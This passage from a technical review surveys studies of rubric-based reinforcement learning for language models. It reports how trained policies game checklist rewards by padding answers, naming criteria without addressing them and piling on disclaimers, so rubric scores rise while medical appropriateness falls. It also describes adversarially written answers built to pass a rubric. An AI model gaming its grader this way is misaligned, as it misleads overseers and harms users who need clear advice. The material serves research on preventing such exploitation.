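| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the criteria mostly reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether the content is correct or that forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of correctness and prohibition criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

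For a given prompt, checkpoints that wrote longer responses also met more of the "include something" criteria ($r = 0.525$) and no more of the others. Both length and these passes rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The explanation still fits the model of two tricks well, because in these rubrics adding material is the one change that can improve scores on nearly all the criteria at once.

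The 78.4% figure should be read with caution because the instructions the panel used when judging without the rubric weren't neutral. They named five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No doctors compared the two sets of answers. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in a separate training set-up. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. In creative writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy, so the harm from omission depends on the field.

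The reversal was also milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to correctness and prohibitions. The trained policy's overall rating there was 0.24 points below the untrained model's, compared with 1.02 on the team's own prompts. Criteria against errors and padding may explain the smaller gap, but the prompts also differ, and the policy had not trained on HealthBench's criteria. Nobody in these experiments retrained a policy after adding such criteria.

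Judge strength still mattered in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. When GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without a rubric, the medical policy's score fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the score fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. A developer with a weak judge would probably gain more by switching to a stronger one than by writing more criteria.

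### The missing experiment on the number of questions

None of these studies changes only the number of criteria and measures exploitation. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, come close on the first half. They trained four policies with rubrics that differed in size:

| Criteria per rubric | Research tasks | Expert reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
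| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

Longer rubrics did best on research tasks, which reward broad coverage, and the shortest did best on expert reasoning. The second-shortest came last on both, so any trend is weak. A low benchmark score could come from exploitation, poor criteria or ordinary variation between runs. The rubrics also differed in their number of broad headings.

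A long list of questions offers little protection if the policy's own mistakes shape it. Mei and colleagues observed exploitation in a separate test, in which a 30-billion-parameter policy repeatedly wrote the rubrics for its own next round of training. By the fourth round, its score on research tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* varied the number of draft rubrics, but only when testing the judge. Yang and colleagues measured exploitation but changed which criteria counted at each step, though every criterion still counted at some point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed the number of scores. On physicians' criteria that training never used, the untrained model scored 54.1, a policy trained on the sum of separate verdicts scored 26.0, and one trained on a single rating of the whole list scored 36.7. This is evidence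 against the idea that more separate scores are safer, but the two rewards also differ in how the criteria are combined.

A direct test would start with one rubric of 16 criteria per prompt and train on random subsets of 1, 4, 8 and 16, with several subsets and several runs at each size. The judge, the optimizer and the number of judge calls would stay the same, with repeated calls for the smaller sets. A direct rating would be a further comparison. At each checkpoint, a reference panel would recheck the criteria the judge had credited, and experts who hadn't seen the rubric would compare the answers with the untrained model's. A planted bonus in the style of CHERRL would be attached to one criterion in some runs and to all of them in others. This would show whether dilution works when the weakness is specific to one question.

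## How combining the verdicts changes what the policy learns

A criterion sum can mislead a policy even if every verdict is right and the rubric leaves nothing out. An answer to the bicarbonate question that meets every criterion except recommending roughly 150 mEq earns 4.3 of the 5.3 available points, or 0.81. Response C, which recommends the safe dose but shows no arithmetic, earns 0.49. Points from easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, which is called *compensation*. A *conjunctive* rule fails any answer that misses a critical criterion, just as a driving examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light however well they park. Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion the same way.

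### What meeting one more criterion earns

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a rollout meets criterion $i$, and $w_i$ its weight. Under a sum, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer gets right. Now suppose the criteria form one group, which earns its reward only if all its members hold. If they hold independently, the expected reward is the product of the probabilities, and the rate becomes

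$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \ne i} p_j.$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives this formula for a rubric with several groups, where each group's share of the total weight multiplies the product. Here are three equally weighted criteria, with the gain in expected reward from raising one probability by 0.1:

| Criterion | Current probability | Gain under a sum | Gain under a group |
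|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Uses the patient's values | 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Recommends the safe dose | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.072 |

When the reward sums the verdicts, including the warning slightly more reliably raises the reward as much as including the dose slightly more reliably, and the warning is probably much easier to learn. When the verdicts are grouped, the same improvement on the dose raises the reward 4.5 times as much as on the warning, because the dose is usually the only item missing.

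The drawback of the conjunctive reward is that it produces more ties. Only 14% of rollouts meet all three criteria, so 29% of groups of eight rollouts tie, compared with 2% under the sum. If the policy met each criterion only 20% of the time, 94% of groups would tie, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the conjunctive reward.

### The same criteria, scored in different ways

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by changing how the judge scores a rubric while keeping the criteria's wording fixed. Its main runs trained Qwen3-4B for 300 GRPO steps on medical prompts, with rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria and three runs per reward. The training judge received the whole rubric in every condition.

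In *verbatim grouping*, a model sorted the criteria into two to five groups without rewording them, and the judge passed a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, also rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends in a *failure clause*, which names a fault that fails the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the score on detailed, prompt-specific criteria that resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set that physicians agreed on and training never used. One of these criteria is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek's agreement with physicians' labels was 0.62, close to an average physician's 0.65, but the gap was wider on complex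 responses (0.45 against 0.57).

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criterion sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Verbatim grouping | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole-checklist rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with everything merged into one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

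When the policy was trained on the sum of the verdicts, appropriateness fell by 28.1 points while coverage rose. Verbatim grouping recovered about a third of that loss, the whole-checklist rating recovered 38%, and both also improved coverage. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. The ProRubric policy met both criteria with a reply of 5,277 characters.

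In this experiment, one score informed by all the criteria worked better than many scores added up. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding, and it also held for an 8-billion-parameter policy, where the whole-checklist rating reached 47.6 and the sum 29.5. The experiment didn't include a direct rating, so the result isn't evidence in favour of one. By DeepSeek's scoring, none of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training.

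The results don't show that strictness caused the improvement, because giving each group partial credit worked about as well as giving it all-or-nothing credit. The judge, rather than code, also decided whether each group held, so grouping changed how the judge read the answer as well as how the verdicts were combined. Multiplying the separate verdicts in code would isolate the effect of combining them.

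Merging all the items into one pass-or-fail group produced frequent ties, as the tie calculation predicts. In 63% to 66% of rollout groups, every rollout received the same reward. The whole-checklist rating also returns one number, but its ten-point scale leaves more room to separate rollouts.

Edits to the untrained model's answers show what each reward favours before any training. These are average changes on a 100-point scale, where a harmless paraphrase adds about 1 point:

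| Edit | Criterion sum | Verbatim grouping | Whole-checklist rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommends a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Deletes the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping, but no design penalized answers much for losing the key advice. With grouped rewards, a likely reason is that the policy's answers already failed many groups before training, and once a group has failed, failing another item in it does not lower the reward further.

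### Length, drift and weights

The sum-trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Halving the response limit in training reduced the average to 6,800, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1, with coverage at 30.4. Because these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, the test weakens the explanation that length made the answers worse but does not rule it out.

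A KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, had a larger effect. Each cell gives appropriateness, then coverage:

| KL coefficient | Criterion sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

With the summed reward, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. ProRubric with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 kept most of the original appropriateness and about half of its coverage gain. For medical advice, that looks like a better trade-off than any reward without a penalty.

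Adjusting the weights in the sum didn't help. One version tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria zero weight, and penalized needless tests. With those changes, appropriateness was 25.3.

Weights can also fail to have their intended effect when the judge gives continuous scores, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose a judge's probability of "yes" averages 0.9 for answers that warn about overcorrection and 0.1 for answers that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for answers that do and don't explain partial correction. With equal weights, the warning moves the reward four times as much as the explanation does. Fan and colleagues tried to equalize such gaps using correct labels, but the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Stretching a small gap also stretches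 the noise around it. Clipping extreme scores worked better.

Adding a criterion that every response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking did raise appropriateness, from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.7 to 44.1 under the whole-checklist rating. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this result separately because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. But it raised appropriateness under the sum almost as much as verbatim grouping did, so the lack of this criterion seems to have mattered about as much as the aggregation.

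The model with the best appropriateness score, 66.3, learned by imitating answers that a rubric had picked as the best of six, and never trained on a rubric reward. It got worse in other ways, including a drop of 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark. Still, using a rubric to select examples seems to have done much less harm than optimizing a policy against one.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

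The damage varied widely between fields. The next table uses four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition, on 200 prompts per field. The last column is from a single run per reward.

| Field | Untrained score | Change under the sum | Change under ProRubric | Verbatim grouping compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +11.0 |
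| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +7.6 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.5 |

Verbatim grouping probably helped little in science because there was less name-dropping to prevent. Science criteria require things like a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers, versus 37 of 300 in medicine. A whole-checklist rating also gained at most 3.2 points over the sum in science. Only ProRubric's rewritten groups gained more, averaging 7.5 points.

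Correct but unrequested material also raised the summed score, by 10.8 points in science, 22.7 in medicine and 18.9 in writing. The writing answers improved anyway, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps extra material does less harm in a story because there is no urgent decision for it to obscure. But the subject may not be the cause, since the rubrics also differ, with about 7.5 criteria per prompt in science and 27 to 32 in the other fields.

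A grouped reward is also a poor choice when the aim is breadth. On ResearchQA, which gives higher scores for wide coverage of the literature, the policy trained on the sum scored 62.9 and the one trained with ProRubric scored 61.1.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

A group treats its members alike, but some criteria only make sense if another one holds. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, distinguish two kinds of link. Credit for using evidence has a *prerequisite*, that the facts are right. A penalty for omitting a medical caveat has an *activation* condition, that the answer gives medical advice at all. Their method, GEAR, maps these links once for each rubric and then discounts each criterion's score $p_i$:

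$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big[\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

Here $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition.

Response B passes two criteria: applying the formula and using the patient's values. Suppose a developer makes the safe dose a strong prerequisite for both. B's credit then falls from 1.7 points to 0.34, and its reward falls from 0.32 to 0.06. C's reward stays at 0.49.

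Lv and colleagues compared this with a plain sum and with *hard gating*, which removes all of a criterion's credit when something it depends on fails. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three runs each:

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the sum, probably because one wrong rejection removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. On human-labelled cases, hard gating kept 23% of the credit that dependent criteria should have received, while GEAR kept 65%. The training judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, and strict rules may work better with a more accurate judge.

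Rewording the criteria provides much of the benefit without the formula. When Lv and colleagues wrote the same conditions into each criterion and used an ordinary sum, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer could try this first.

All these scores come from rubrics, so they are closer to measures of coverage than of appropriateness. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 72.9% of non-tied pairs, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether they were medically or legally correct.

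A strict rule can also work well when the task is strict. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained a policy to follow detailed instructions. It scored 58.1 when the reward required every criterion, 53.6 when the reward was the fraction met, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. The benchmark also counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, so the strict reward matched the test. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes sparsity and ambiguity as the drawbacks of combining a list of constraints into one reward, and the strict rule is more prone to sparsity.

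*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, is strict only about serious mistakes. An answer earns weighted partial credit for meeting ordinary criteria but loses all of it if a pitfall is confirmed. If overcorrection were the pitfall, B would get no credit for its arithmetic, while an answer that only left out a step would keep most of its reward.

### Scoring a different subset at each step

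Rubric Dropout, the method from the previous section that ignores a random share of the criteria at each step, changes the sum over time. Yang and colleagues explain why this might discourage narrow tricks. Let $\delta_k$ be how far a rollout's verdict on criterion $k$ lies above its group's average. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the rollout's lead over the group, before GRPO rescales it, has

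$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose one rollout leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first rollout and 1 for the second. The first rollout's lead disappears on half of the steps, and the second's on one step in sixteen. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

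The same arithmetic shows two weaknesses in dropout. Added length raises many verdicts at once, so dropout still rewards it as it would a real improvement. A safe dose, however, gives a response a lead on only one criterion, which dropout can remove. On steps that drop the dose criterion and keep the rest of the bicarbonate rubric, B outscores C by 0.40 to 0.37, as it did when the rubric's author forgot that criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting some criteria from dropout but didn't test this. A developer should exempt any criterion that is safety-critical.

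Exam boards use a similar defence when they write alternate forms of a test, so that memorizing one form helps little with the next. They build every form from the same plan, with matching topics and difficulty, and adjust the scores to make the forms comparable. GRPO doesn't need the score adjustment if all rollouts of a prompt are graded on the same subset of the rubric, because it compares only those rollouts with each other. But random subsets follow no plan, so one may have no question about the dose, and GRPO can't correct for that. Drawing at least one criterion from each part of the construct would make the subsets more like alternate forms. Exam boards also keep writing new questions, whereas dropout reuses a fixed pool, and the policy is eventually trained on all of it.

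In a check on eight science prompts, dropping half of the criteria removed only about 20% of the variance in reward between rollouts, because the remaining criteria measured much of what the dropped ones did.

For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the average gap between the training judge's score and the stronger judge's fell when half the criteria were dropped, from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. At step 600, the training judge accepted about 87% of medical criteria in both runs, but the stronger judge accepted 48.7% without dropout and 52.3% with it.

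The medical evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, dropping half the criteria reportedly raised the score by 3.0 points, from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1 and so showed no gain. The larger policy's 7.0-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Dropout barely changed the policy's peak score, which was 31.2 in medicine without it and 31.5 with it, so a developer who regularly checks the policy with a stronger judge could get nearly the same result without dropout by stopping training near the peak. POW3R, which puts more weight on criteria that currently separate the rollouts, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0 against 28.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

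### Repairing the criteria

No way of combining verdicts can make up for a criterion that accepts the wrong answers. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such criteria before training starts. One model writes a bad answer designed to pass the whole rubric, and another confirms that the answer passes and has a serious defect. A third revises the rubric until the bad answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the revision kept the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

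On the bicarbonate rubric, an attacker might recommend 150 mEq over four hours and then the other 630 mEq straight afterwards. This answer would meet the dose criterion. A repaired criterion could require new blood tests before any further dose.

Rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so sharper questions explain the improvement better than additional ones do. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%.

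In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were under a point. The experiments didn't track whether the policies later found new weaknesses.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric during training. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted everything that justified the credit. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Their reward therefore applies a conjunctive rule within each criterion. The judge scores whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three scores counts.

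Between training stages, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often and rewords ambiguous criteria. It accepts a new wording only if the judge then agrees better with a panel of other judges on held-out responses. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest prompts, Qwen3-4B rose from 8.8 to 13.0 with this method, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO reached 13.3 without reweighting or rewording criteria, and each result comes from one run.

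Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final rubric without revising it further. The policy scored only 9.0, below ordinary GRPO. One explanation is that the final rubric suited the mistakes of a policy late in training but not those of one just starting out. If so, a rubric revised during one run may not be the best one for the next.
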